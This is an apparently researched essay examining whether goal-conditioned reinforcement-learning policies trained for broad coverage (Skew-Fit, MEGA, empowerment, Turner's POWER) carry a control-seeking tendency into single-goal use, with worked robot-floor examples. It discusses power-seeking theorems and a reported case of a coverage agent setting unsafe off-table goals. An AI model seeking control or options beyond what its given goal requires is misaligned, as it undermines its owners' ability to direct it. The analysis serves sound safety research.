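# Do goal-conditioned policies trained for broad coverage seek control when given a single goal?

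## Goal-conditioned policies, goal samplers and what control-seeking means

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single controller, called a policy, to reach many different goals. The policy takes the current state of the world and a goal as inputs, and outputs an action. In some systems, a part of the training program called the goal sampler selects the goals the policy trains on, aiming to spread the states the agent reaches in training as widely and evenly as possible. This spread is called coverage. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020) trained a real robot this way, with a sampler that favours rarely seen states. The robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without any hand-designed reward.

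An imaginary wheeled robot operates on a floor with a central hall and four rooms, A, B, C and D, each of which opens only onto the hall. The door of room D latches behind anything that enters, so the robot can't leave D until someone carries it out. For weeks the sampler sends the robot all over the floor, and someone returns it to the hall after each practice run. Then the owner gives it a single goal, room D, and walks away. Does the robot drive into D, or does it stay in the hall because practice at going anywhere has given the policy a general tendency to stay where it can still go anywhere?

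The answer depends on what the training rewards, and on which of several quantities one means by "control".

### How one policy learns many goals

Reinforcement learning describes a task by a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another state. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, in which each later reward usually counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

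R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Training optimizes a policy for high expected return. In the goal-conditioned version, the policy and value functions also depend on a goal g. The policy π(a|s,g) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The value function V(s,g) is the expected return from s when the agent pursues g, and Q(s,a,g) is the expected return when the agent starts with action a.

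*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward of −1 for every step on which the goal does not hold and 0 when it does. The goal can be a complete state of the world or a single property of it, such as the position of a box on a table, and it stays the same for the whole episode. If one route to the goal takes five steps and another takes nine, their returns are −5 and −9 without discounting, or about −4.1 and −6.1 with γ = 0.9. The shorter route has the higher return in both cases, and neither route's return depends on how many other places the robot could have reached along the way. These are properties of the reward, and we still need to find out whether the trained network behaves accordingly.

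An agent learns very little at first from a reward this sparse. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a target pattern. Once n exceeds about 40, a standard learner never reaches the target by chance, so its reward is always −1 and it learns nothing. Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, is to store each failed episode a second time as if the goal had been a state the agent reached. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. A standard algorithm that estimates Q with a neural network solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. With the same method, a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects, and the resulting policies also worked on a physical arm.

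Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general training loop that fits most systems of this family:

1. The goal sampler chooses a goal.
2. The policy acts on that goal for one episode, usually with some random noise on top so that the agent tries new things.
3. The program stores every step in the replay buffer, the store of past experience, as a record of state, action, reward, next state and goal.
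4. It draws a batch of records, replaces some of the goals with ones that the agent reached later in the same episode, and recomputes the rewards to match.
5. It updates the policy and the value function on that batch, and the loop starts again.

Andrychowicz and colleagues relabel records when they store them, while Pitis and colleagues do so when they draw them, but the difference doesn't matter here. The procedure is still in use. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) changes only the form of the substitute goals. Systems differ mainly in how they choose goals, compute rewards and relabel. For instance, the sampler of Pitis and colleagues picks goals that the agent has reached, but only rarely.

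Two details of the loop matter later. The noise in step 2 is part of training, and an evaluation of the finished policy can omit it. The substitute goals in step 4 are always goals the agent reached, which biases the data towards success.

Someone with a single goal may still have reason to use a policy trained on many. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that training on multiple goals can work better than training only on the one that matters, and they recommend their approach even for single-task use. So the example of the robot whose owner only ever wanted it in room D is less contrived than it looks.

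### Variety and influence in bits

Coverage usually means entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is H = −Σ p·log₂ p, in bits. If the robot ends its runs in each of the four rooms equally often, the entropy of its final position is 2 bits. If it ends half of them in A, a quarter in B and an eighth each in C and D, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If it always ends in A, the entropy is zero.

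Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. For the commanded goal G and the final state S,

I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S) = H(S) − H(S|G),

where H(G|S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains for someone who has seen where the robot ended up. The right-hand form explains the appeal for people who design coverage methods: the quantity is large when the robot ends up in many different places and the command settles which. The table works it out for six ways of behaving, when the owner names each of the four rooms equally often.

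| What the robot does | Entropy of final room | Mutual information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the room named | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Goes to the right room three times in four, otherwise to one of the others at random | 2 bits | 0.79 bits | 75% |
| Goes to A for A or B, to C for C or D | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Picks a room at random | 2 bits | 0 | 25% |
| Always goes to A | 0 | 0 | 25% |
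| Goes to the room after the one named | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

The robot that picks at random has perfect coverage but ignores its instructions. The last row illustrates a more general result. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that shuffling which behaviour goes with which goal leaves the mutual information unchanged, while the success rate can fall to zero. Mutual information is also a property of the whole set of goals. If the owner only ever names room D, then H(G) is zero and so is I(G;S), however well or badly the robot drives. A policy therefore can't increase this quantity within a single episode that has one fixed goal.

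Empowerment applies the same arithmetic to actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the information capacity of the channel that leads from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. In symbols, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′|s),

the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions from s could produce between the choice and the resulting state S′. The actions can be single moves or sequences of n moves. In a world without chance the formula collapses, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach.

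This is easy to count on the imaginary floor. With one move, a robot in the hall can stay put or enter any of four rooms, so the hall has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Room A has 1 bit (stay or leave). Room D has none, a condition that Salge and colleagues liken to the agent's death. With two moves, room A has as many bits as the hall, because the robot can reach every location from either place. Room D remains at zero for any number of moves. An apparent preference for central positions can therefore result from the choice of horizon, whereas irreversible steps make a lasting difference.

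Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes that choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state that matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that counting every difference can mislead. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an assisting robot can connect the person's actions either to the goals or to a board of seven idle switches. Connecting them to the switches yields 9 bits of empowerment but puts every goal out of reach, while connecting them to the goals yields only 3.7 bits but guarantees that the person can reach any of them. Even in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, the state with the most empowerment was also the state with the most mutual information between goal and outcome only 57.8%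 of the time.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure that does count success. Their POWER is the average, over a distribution of reward functions R, of the best return that an agent could get from a state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

V*_R(s) is the return of the best policy for R that starts in s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front rescales the result to the size of a single step's reward. If each of the five places on the floor carries an independent random reward between 0 and 1, room D has a POWER of 1/2, since the robot can collect only D's reward. The hall has a POWER of 5/6, the expected value of the highest of the five rewards. Room A's POWER is within 1 − γ of the hall's, again because the robot can walk back out.

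POWER depends heavily on the distribution, as Turner and colleagues stress. If the only reward is for being in D, then D has the highest possible POWER, equal to the hall's. For a single known goal, POWER is a rescaled value function for that goal, and "seeking power" and "pursuing the goal" describe the same behaviour. Their theorems concern a spread of goals, since they describe what most reward functions make optimal in environments with certain symmetries. Anyone who claims that a policy seeks control beyond its goal must therefore specify what that control is over. For a policy trained for broad coverage, the obvious candidate is the set of goals it practised on, and the worry is that it keeps acting as if any of them might still come up.

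### Measuring empowerment, using it and chasing it

In this literature, "empowerment" refers to three different activities, and much of the worry about coverage training comes from conflating them.

One is measurement, as when someone computes that the hall has 2.32 bits of empowerment and room D has none. The calculation maximises over possible behaviour, but nobody carries that behaviour out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising behaviour a device for scoring the state, and Salge and colleagues likewise distinguish it from the actions of an empowerment-driven agent.

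Another is learning skills that make use of the empowerment available from a given starting point. Pitis and colleagues define empowerment for a goal-conditioned agent as the capacity of the channel from commanded goals to achieved goals, starting from the initial state. A robot that starts in the hall and reliably goes to whichever of four rooms its owner names realises 2 of the hall's 2.32 bits. Training helps the policy use more of this capacity but does not reward it for moving somewhere with more capacity, at least while every episode starts afresh from the same place. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary goal-reaching is a special case of "variational empowerment". In its objective, a second model predicts the goal from the state, and the policy earns reward when the prediction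 is good. If that model is fixed to a bell curve centred on the current state, the reward becomes minus the squared distance to the goal, up to scale and a constant. A policy can therefore be accurately described as trained to maximise empowerment even if it was rewarded only for getting close to its goal.

Seeking empowerment is a different case, in which the agent is rewarded for being in states where the measure is high. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) report in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the usual way to combine such a reward with a task is a weighted sum, α times the intrinsic reward plus β times the task reward. With the one-move figures for the floor and room D as the goal, each step in the hall gives a reward of 2.32α − β, and each step in D gives zero. If α exceeds about 0.43β, the best policy is to stay in the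 hall for ever. Salge and colleagues list this as a clear reason against using empowerment when somebody wants a particular state that has little of it, because an empowerment maximiser will not go there.

An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for novel or rarely seen states, differs from a reward for empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore; an agent in a state with high empowerment can leave the rest of the world unexamined. The exploration bonus would send the robot into D because it had seldom been there, whereas an empowerment reward would keep it out.

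### Why a robot might stay in the hall

Suppose a trained robot with one goal stays in the hall or keeps returning to it. This behavior could have at least three different causes.

The robot's detour may be instrumental option-keeping. Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective. If the goal is room A, the floor is slippery and the direct path runs past the latching door, a robot that swings wide through the middle of the hall is protecting its chance of reaching A. It keeps other rooms reachable only as a by-product. If the floor were dry, the detour should disappear.

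The robot may be returning to the central hall to explore. If it does not yet know which door leads to room A, it has to try doors, and the doors are in the hall. These returns should die out as it learns the layout. If they do not, the first explanations to consider are leftover training noise and a poor map.

The policy may instead have a control-seeking disposition, meaning that it keeps states reachable or makes more states reachable even where this lowers the expected return for its current goal. For example, the robot's goal is room D, the route is known, the floor is dry and the door works, but the robot still waits outside, receiving a reward of −1 per step. Only this would be an inherited drive in the sense of the robot example, a tendency carried over from the practice regime that the present goal does not require. The other two follow from the goal and the circumstances, and a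 policy that had never practised any other goal could show them.

Control-seeking can be distinguished from simple pursuit of the given goal only where keeping options open reduces return on that goal. If the quickest way to room A is through the hall, a control-seeking robot and one that pursues only A take the same path, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. If two routes tie, a habit of taking the more open one is little evidence of control-seeking, because it loses no return. Lost return is not enough by itself, since a clumsy policy loses return too. The policy would have to lose return by consistently choosing options that leave more states reachable, in places where it has demonstrably learned the better route.

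## Which part of the training system is rewarded for coverage

A policy would most directly acquire a tendency to seek control if training rewarded it for doing so. Systems built for coverage do pursue an objective that increases as the agent reaches more places. How this affects the finished policy depends on which part of the training system increases that objective and what signal the policy itself learns from.

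### Splitting the objective

Designers often state one objective for the whole system, the mutual information between the commanded goal G and the final state S. By definition,

I(S;G) = Σ p(g,s) · log₂ [p(g,s) / (p(g)·p(s))].

Factorising p(g,s) as p(g)·p(s|g) or as p(s)·p(g|s) gives the two forms above, H(S) − H(S|G) and H(G) − H(G|S). Using the first form requires measuring and raising the entropy of the states the robot ends up in, which Pong and colleagues call intractable in general. The second is easier to work with because H(G) depends only on which goals the sampler chooses. The policy can lower the remaining term, H(G|S), by reaching the goal it is given.

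If the sampler stays fixed while the program updates the policy's weights θ, H(G) is constant, so any gain in mutual information has to come from a lower H(G|S). *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) makes this explicit for an objective called Goal-Conditioned Empowerment, in which the sampler is also a small learned policy. The sampler takes the starting state as input and outputs a box of possible goals, with a centre and a width in each dimension. It is rewarded for a large box and for goals inside the box that the agent can achieve. The program alternates between training the goal-conditioned policy on goals in and around the current box and resizing the box to match what the policy can now reach. *Hierarchical Empowerment* notes that "the entropy term can be ignored" for the goal-conditioned policy, which leaves an ordinary goal-reaching problem.

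Spreading out cannot raise I(S;G) above H(G), even though the policy affects H(S), which appears in the other form of the mutual information, H(S) − H(S|G). Suppose the owner of the robot on the imaginary floor names only rooms A and B, equally often. A robot that always obeys has H(S) = 1 bit and H(S|G) = 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit, which equals H(G). Now suppose the robot adds some variety. When told A, it goes to A or C at random, and when told B, it goes to B or D at random. H(S) rises to 2 bits, but H(S|G) rises to 1 bit, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the named room, it now earns that reward half as often.

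Pong and colleagues treat lowering H(G|S) and reaching goals as one objective, because a perfect goal-reaching policy leaves no uncertainty about the goal. The converse fails, as with the robot that always drives to the room after the one named. What closes the gap in practice is a substitution. For any model q(g|s) that guesses the goal from the final state,

−H(G|S) ≥ E[log q(G|S)],

so the program can give the policy log q(G|S) as its reward and push up a lower bound. If q is a fixed formula that scores closeness to the goal, the policy's objective becomes

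Σ_g p(g) · E[log q(g|S) | g],

a sum with one term per goal, and nothing the robot does when told B appears in the term for A. A policy that could store a separate answer for every goal would maximise each term on its own. (A neural network shares weights between goals, which is a different route by which habits could spread.) The exact H(G|S) doesn't separate like this, since the probability that the goal was A, given that the robot is in A, depends on how often other commands also lead there. So the division of labour rests on the fixed formula as much as on the algebra.

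It also holds only for one update at a time. Over weeks of training the policy does influence H(G), because the sampler learns from the places the policy has reached. But in the standard setup the policy gets no credit for behaving in ways that bring it broader or easier goals in later episodes, because the return only counts reward from the current episode.

### Skew-Fit

Skew-Fit, the method of Pong and colleagues, solves a practical problem with H(G). The distribution with the highest entropy is the uniform one, but a robot that sees through a camera has no list of valid states to sample uniformly from, and almost every random array of pixels is noise. So the sampler has to build its distribution out of states the robot has already visited:

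1. Draw goals from the current sampler, a generative model q, and let the policy pursue them. Collect the states that result.
2. Give each collected state s the weight q(s)^α, where α is a negative number. States that q considers rare get large weights.
3. Resample the collected states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a new q to the resampled states and start again.

With α = 0, the weights are all equal and the procedure just copies past experience. With α = −1 and an accurate q, a single round yields the uniform distribution. The robot in the earlier example ends half its runs in A, a quarter in B and an eighth each in C and D, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. With α = −1/2, the new shares are about 37%, 26%, 18% and 18%, or 1.94 bits. If the robot reaches those goals reliably, another round gives 1.98 bits. Exponents closer to zero take more rounds but are less sensitive to errors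 in q, the estimate of where the robot has been. Pong and colleagues used −1/2 for opening doors, −1 for pushing and picking up objects, and −2.5 for a simulated four-legged "ant" in a labyrinth.

The goal distribution provably converges to uniform if the set of valid states is bounded, the number of samples goes to infinity, every state has some chance of occurring, and the policy and the fitting procedure respond smoothly to small changes in the goals. Random actions can ensure that every state has some chance of occurring if the agent can get from any state to any other. When q is imperfect, a mild enough exponent still provably raises the entropy, as long as q tends to assign high density where the true density is high.

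The most important condition here is that the states the policy reaches have at least as much entropy as the goals it receives. Pong and colleagues point out that otherwise a policy could ignore its goals and stay in a single state, however diverse the goals are. If a robot stayed in A whatever goal it received, the sampler would receive only A as data and would shrink to A when refitted. The mathematics assumes that the policy meets the condition. In the working system, the policy meets it to the extent that it learns to reach its goals, and no term in its reward encourages it to meet the condition in any other way.

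One Skew-Fit experiment, set in a simulated building with four rooms, isolated the goal sampler almost completely. It replaced the learned policy with an idealised one that reached any goal with only a little noise. This policy did no learning and received no reward. With α = 0, the goals stayed close to the starting position, while with Skew-Fit they spread almost uniformly over all the rooms. In this experiment, at least, coverage rose to nearly its maximum with no change in the policy.

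### MEGA and OMEGA

Pitis and colleagues argue that even uniform sampling is too cautious for distant goals, because most of the goals it picks are well within what the agent can already do. Their method, Maximum Entropy Goal Achievement (MEGA), picks goals at the edge of that range. It draws 100 candidates from the goals achieved so far, discards those that the value function rates as out of reach, and gives the agent the remaining goal with the lowest estimated density.

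The rule comes from choosing the goal that would most increase the entropy of the achieved goals. If the policy reliably achieves the goals it is given, adding a little weight to a goal with share p changes the entropy at a rate of −log₂ p − H, where H is the current entropy. For the robot with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, that rate is −0.75 for A, +0.25 for B and +1.25 for C or D. Another visit to A would therefore lower the entropy, and a visit to C or D would raise it most.

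The user may care about particular goals, such as the far corner of a maze. OMEGA is the variant for this case. With probability α (not the exponent in Skew-Fit) it commands one of the desired goals, and otherwise it falls back on MEGA:

α = 1 / max(b + D, 1).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the achieved goals cover the desired ones, and Pitis and colleagues set b to −3. When the agent has never been anywhere near a desired goal, D is infinite and α, the share of commands that are desired goals, is zero. That share is a quarter at D = 7 and reaches 100% once D falls to 4. OMEGA thus phases out the pressure towards coverage during training. In the maze experiments, the entropy of the achieved goals rose quickly and then declined as OMEGA moved over to the desired goals. Anyone judging such a system should therefore ask when the pressure towards coverage was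 active.

Those experiments are good evidence about where coverage comes from, because Pitis and colleagues gave every method the same learning algorithm and reward and changed essentially only the rule for selecting goals. In a two-dimensional maze, MEGA and OMEGA expanded the range of achieved goals much faster than the others and solved the task. Samplers that copied past experience, or spread goals evenly over it, failed to solve it within a million steps. Random actions also contributed to coverage. Each time the agent reached its goal during a training episode, the program raised the probability of a random action by ten percentage points, so that the agent would wander around the frontier instead of staying still. The program adds these actions from outside the policy, which earns no reward for them.

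Pitis and colleagues nevertheless describe the combined system as maximising an "empowerment"-like objective, which could easily mislead a reader looking for a drive. They write it as

max over p_b of H[achieved goals] − H[achieved goals | commanded goals].

The distribution of goals that the sampler commands in practice is p_b. The maximisation is over p_b, so the sampler handles the first entropy and learning to reach goals handles the second. The paper calls the result only empowerment-like because the first entropy covers the whole replay buffer, including episodes from much older versions of the policy, whereas real empowerment concerns what the current policy can do.

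The method is also off-policy, meaning that the program learns about one way of behaving from data that another produced. Relabelling makes this possible. Earlier methods had the agent practise on the same distribution of goals for which they were maximising empowerment. Pitis and colleagues consider this unnecessary, because the commanded goals only have to produce useful data, which relabelling can turn into lessons about any other goals. Since the practice goals are a means of collecting data, it is even harder to interpret them as something the policy is rewarded for preferring.

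### When the blocks went on the floor

In the task FetchStack2, a simulated robot arm has 50 steps to stack one block on another at a given spot on a table with no walls. The performance of MEGA, a coverage-driven agent, began to deteriorate on this task after about five million steps. Pitis and colleagues attribute this to the agent pursuing hard-to-achieve goals off the table, which they had not intended. They add that an unconstrained agent of this kind may start to set unsafe goals.

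"Agent" here means the sampler and the policy together, but this question requires treating them separately. MEGA only commands goals that the agent has achieved before, so blocks must have fallen off the table before it commanded floor positions. Pitis and colleagues confirm that the arm often knocked blocks onto the floor. The recorded floor positions therefore came from clumsy or random movements by the policy. The sampler then commanded these positions because there were few of them and their density was low. The policy often failed to reach them. MEGA's success rate on its own goals was around 50% in the open-table tasks, partly because it is so hard to return a block on the floor to a position it previously occupied.

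The sampler chose the floor as a target, and it is no longer used when an owner asks the finished policy to stack two blocks. However, the policy stacks worse because it spent much of its practice on useless goals. OMEGA, which shifted to the desired goals, stayed stable.

The failure also shows that pressure towards coverage can conflict with pressure to keep options open. A system that sought control would keep the blocks on the table, where the arm can still move them, but the sampler favoured the floor, where the arm can't retrieve them. It would likewise favour room D, with its latching door, for as long as D was rare.

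### Rarity in the replay buffer

A designer can also add coverage later in the loop, when the program chooses which past episodes to learn from. Zhao, Sun and Tresp (2019), in *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, start from an objective that looks like a payment to the policy for diversity:

E[log(1/p(τ)) · Σ r],

where τ is the series of goal states that an episode passed through and p(τ) is how common that series is in the buffer. They liken it to maximising empowerment. Read literally, it would make the reward for one goal depend on behaviour under all the others, because p(τ) pools every episode.

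Zhao and colleagues' program doesn't use this reward directly, because the logarithm has no upper limit and makes training unstable. Instead, they derive a lower bound that keeps the ordinary return and changes only the sampling. The program draws episodes in proportion to p(1 − p) rather than p. For the robot's four rooms, this would raise the entropy of the training data from 1.75 to 1.91 bits. The final version ranks episodes by rarity and replays the rarest most often. On a pick-and-place task, the change raised a standard learner's success rate from 39% to 76%.

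Replaying an episode more often gives it more influence on the network but doesn't change its rewards. The extra weight wouldn't change the best behaviour on any goal for a policy with unlimited memory, but it shifts a real network's accuracy towards rare goals. It doesn't send the agent anywhere new by itself. When Pitis and colleagues combined it with a sampler that always commands the desired goals, the agent still failed to cross their maze. Skew-Fit combines this kind of weighting with its own sampler by drawing half of the substitute goals used in relabelling from the skewed distribution.

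### Where the division fails

The separation between sampler and policy depends on a reward that scores each goal independently of the others, which some systems lack.

Choi and colleagues describe a family of methods in which the model that guesses the goal, now called a discriminator, is itself learned. The program alternates between fitting the discriminator to the states that the policy visits under every command and training the policy on the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where z is the command. The best discriminator is the true posterior,

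q(z|s) = p(z)·p(s|z) / Σ_z′ p(z′)·p(s|z′),

and the sum in the denominator runs over all commands. Suppose a robot has four commands, numbered 1 to 4 and equally frequent, and goes to room A on command 1. If no other command leads to A, being there earns 2 bits. If command 2 also leads there half the time, q falls to 2/3 and the reward to 1.42 bits. If all four commands lead to A, the reward is zero. The robot's behaviour on command 1 is the same in all three cases.

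Here the policy's reward does depend on its whole repertoire, but the policy still isn't rewarded for keeping options open. Choi and colleagues apply the reward to all the states the robot visits, and a robot that passes through the hall on every command gets no reward there, because the hall gives no clue to the command. It does best to leave quickly for somewhere distinctive. Having more commands than easily reachable rooms could push the robot to extend its reach, because some commands would get more reward by leading further away, perhaps through a door that the robot must first learn to open. Even so, each of these would be a command to go to a fixed destination. *Hierarchical Empowerment* reports that the pressure to extend reach is weak early in training, when it would be most useful. All skills then stay near the start, so the discriminator can't tell them apart and the reward is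 nearly the same for every behaviour.

The strength of the coupling varies. Choi and colleagues also test a version in which the discriminator is a bell curve centred on the current state and only its widths are learned. They use a simulated point that moves in two dimensions, one of which is disturbed by random gusts. The learned widths were 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the windy one, so an error in the calm dimension reduces the reward about 4.5 times as much. The widths are learned from the misses on all goals, so competence on other goals affects the reward for a given goal, but only by changing the relative weight of errors in each dimension. The highest reward is still at the goal.

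Skew-Fit has a mild leak of this kind when it works from images. A network compresses each camera picture to a short list of numbers, and the reward is minus the distance between the compressed picture and the compressed goal. The program keeps retraining that network on pictures from the whole replay buffer, with rare ones over-represented, so behaviour on other goals affects how the system measures distance on this one. But a picture that matches the goal is always at distance zero, so retraining can never make staying away from the goal earn more reward than reaching it. There is no leak in the ant labyrinth, because the reward there is minus the distance in plain coordinates.

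A more radical departure is to ask the policy itself for coverage. Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with many acceptable outcomes, such as stable molecules, where a learner that finds one and keeps repeating it is of limited use. Writing d(s) for the discounted share of time spent in state s, they maximise

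Σ (d(s) − d(s)²/2)

over the rewarding states. The squared term penalises concentration. The derivative with respect to d(s) is 1 − d(s), and this is the reward their algorithm pays: one minus the current visit frequency in a rewarding state, and zero everywhere else. In each round it trains a new policy on these rewards and adds it to a mixture. If all four rooms count as rewarding and the mixture spends its time in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the next policy earns 0.5 per step in A but 0.875 in C or D.

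This reward for coverage reaches the policy directly, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it can conflict with return. In their tests on four simulated robots, the conflict reduced return only slightly, and the mixture matched the best competing method on return. The reward is hard to apply to the robot in the hall. The policies receive no goal as input, so nobody can give them a single goal. The program draws one policy from the mixture and follows it for a whole episode, so much of the variety can lie between episodes, with each policy pursuing only its own target. The hall isn't a rewarding state, so visiting it earns nothing. If D were the only rewarding room, the formula would still increase until d(D) = 1, so the best policy would drive into D and stay there.

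### Checking a reward term

Examining each term of the policy's reward is more useful than relying on the labels "empowerment" and "coverage", which give very little information about a particular system. The test for each term is whether its value changes when the policy's behaviour on other goals changes, with the state, action and current goal held fixed.

Someone with access to the code can test this. They would record the rewards for a batch of stored steps that all have D as their goal. They would then replace the policy's behaviour on A, B and C with something different, such as random driving, collect new episodes, and refit every component that training normally refits (discriminators, image encoders, visit counts). Finally, they would recompute the rewards of the original steps. The table lists the results that the formulas above imply.

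| Reward the policy receives | Changes with behaviour on other goals? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step until the goal holds (MEGA, Pitis and colleagues) | No | – |
| Minus distance in coordinates (ant labyrinth, Pong and colleagues) | No | – |
| Minus distance between compressed images (robot arm, Pong and colleagues) | Slightly | How the system measures distance |
| Bell curve with learned widths (Choi and colleagues) | Yes | The relative cost of different errors |
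| Fully learned discriminator (Choi and colleagues) | Yes | Which states pay at all |
| One minus visit frequency (Singh and colleagues) | Yes, reading "other goals" as other rewarding states | Which rewarding states pay most |

A "yes" means that the policy's reward depends on its wider repertoire, and someone should work out which behaviour the term favours. As the learned discriminator shows, that may be leaving the hall as fast as possible. A "no" means that the term does not reward coverage, but it may still reward something besides reaching the goal. A bonus for standing in states with high empowerment would get a "no" if the program computed it from a fixed map of the floor. So would the bonus for random actions in soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Pong and colleagues used. We should therefore also ask whether any term could ever give more reward for staying away from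 the goal than for reaching it. The check also has to cover the length of the episode. If the robot receives a new goal without being carried back to the hall, each reward may depend on only one goal, but the sum of the rewards will depend on where the robot ended up after the previous goal.

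## What the best policy for a single known goal does with its options

If the reward depends only on the current goal and the episode ends when the policy reaches it, the policy gains nothing from keeping its other practice goals within reach in itself. The best policy may still keep them within reach or give them all up, depending on the layout of the environment, the risks and the discount factor.

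### Two routes to one goal

Suppose the robot starts at a fork. On one side is a one-way door to a corridor that leads only to goal 1. That trip takes 3 steps. On the other side is a hub from which the robot can reach any of ten goals, including goal 1. Each of these trips takes 5 steps from the fork. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step. For goal 1, the door is therefore worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the hub 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590.

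| Commanded goal | Value of the door | Value of the hub | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 | Door |
| Any one of goals 2 to 10 | 0 | 0.590 | Hub |
| Average over the ten goals | 0.073 | 0.590 | – |

The best policy for goal 1 goes through the door and gives up access to the other nine goals. The best policy for each of those nine chooses the hub.

The bottom row resembles POWER, which also averages the best achievable return over many goals. The hub's average is about eight times the door's. But a robot with a known, fixed goal doesn't act on that average, though one with a hidden or changing goal might. The hub would be worth 0.590 to a robot sent to goal 1, whether the hub led to a thousand goals or only to that one.

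A robot that took the hub anyway would lose 0.139, or 19% of the available return. If it consistently did so despite having learned that the door was quicker and safe, it would have a control-seeking disposition.

The ranking is the same with a reward of −1 per step, under which the two routes return about −2.71 and −4.10.

### When the door may be a trap

Now suppose that with probability p, the robot falls into a pit behind the door and never gets out. The door is then worth (1 − p) · 0.729, which equals the hub's value of 0.590 when p = 0.19. If p is higher, the hub is the better route to goal 1. At p = 0.3, for example, the door is worth 0.510.

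The robot's option-keeping is instrumental, though an observer who didn't know about the pit might think the robot liked having options. If the owner walled off the other nine goals, the threshold would still be 0.19. Only options that help the robot reach goal 1 raise the hub's value. For example, a spare passage from the hub to goal 1 would raise it if debris sometimes blocked the usual one, but a spare passage to goal 7 would not.

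The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. For a detour of d extra steps it is 1 − γ^d, so a two-step detour is worth taking when the risk exceeds about 2% with γ = 0.99, but only when it exceeds 75% with γ = 0.5. Two policies with the same goal can therefore differ greatly in how many options they keep because one discounts the future less. Episode length has a similar effect. If each step gives a reward of −1 without discounting and the program stops the episode after 50 steps, the trap gives a total reward of −50 and the threshold falls to about 4%. Researchers who see a trained robot prefer the hub should therefore check the discount factor, the episode length and the robot's chance of failing behind the door before looking for a drive for control.

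### Most goals go through the hub

The best policy goes through the hub for nine of the ten goals, and the best-known theorems about power-seeking make similar claims about most reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by grouping a reward function with every function made by reassigning its rewards among the states, a set they call an orbit. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the reverse. The orbit of a reward function that gives 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere consists of all functions of that form. If we count only the ten goals here, the orbit of goal 1 has nine members that favour the hub and one that favours the door.

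Turner and colleagues add that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. For goal 1, this means only that most ways of moving the reward elsewhere would make the hub optimal. The hub may not be optimal for goal 1 itself, and here it isn't. One of their corollaries is that policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay for ever. This holds for goal 7 too, since nine of the ten goals lead somewhere else, but it doesn't imply that a robot sent to goal 7 would avoid going there.

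The fork also only partly meets the theorems' conditions. One result covers every discount factor, but it requires the options behind one action to include a relabelled copy of the options behind the other, with the same timing. Relabelling can't turn a three-step trip into a five-step one, so this result doesn't apply. It would apply if the door's corridor also took five steps, but then both routes would be equally good for goal 1.

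Another result concerns average reward over unlimited time, for an agent that can stay at its goal and keep collecting reward. Travel time doesn't matter here, and this result does apply to the fork. Ending up somewhere among goals 2 to 10 is optimal for more of the ten goals than ending up at goal 1. Both routes are again optimal for goal 1, because the agent can reach it by either one and stay there. So even where the theorems apply to the fork, going to the hub is never strictly better for goal 1.

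An action can lead to more POWER without being the best action for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of the best returns, while the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median. A state that is much better for a minority of reward functions can therefore have more POWER even when going elsewhere is optimal for most of them.

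All these counts weight the members of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some members may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. For a goal-conditioned policy, each goal should be weighted by how often the owner names it. If the owner always names goal 1, the robot will never use the hub, as long as the door is safe and the policy is optimal.

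### Decision-makers that can be redirected

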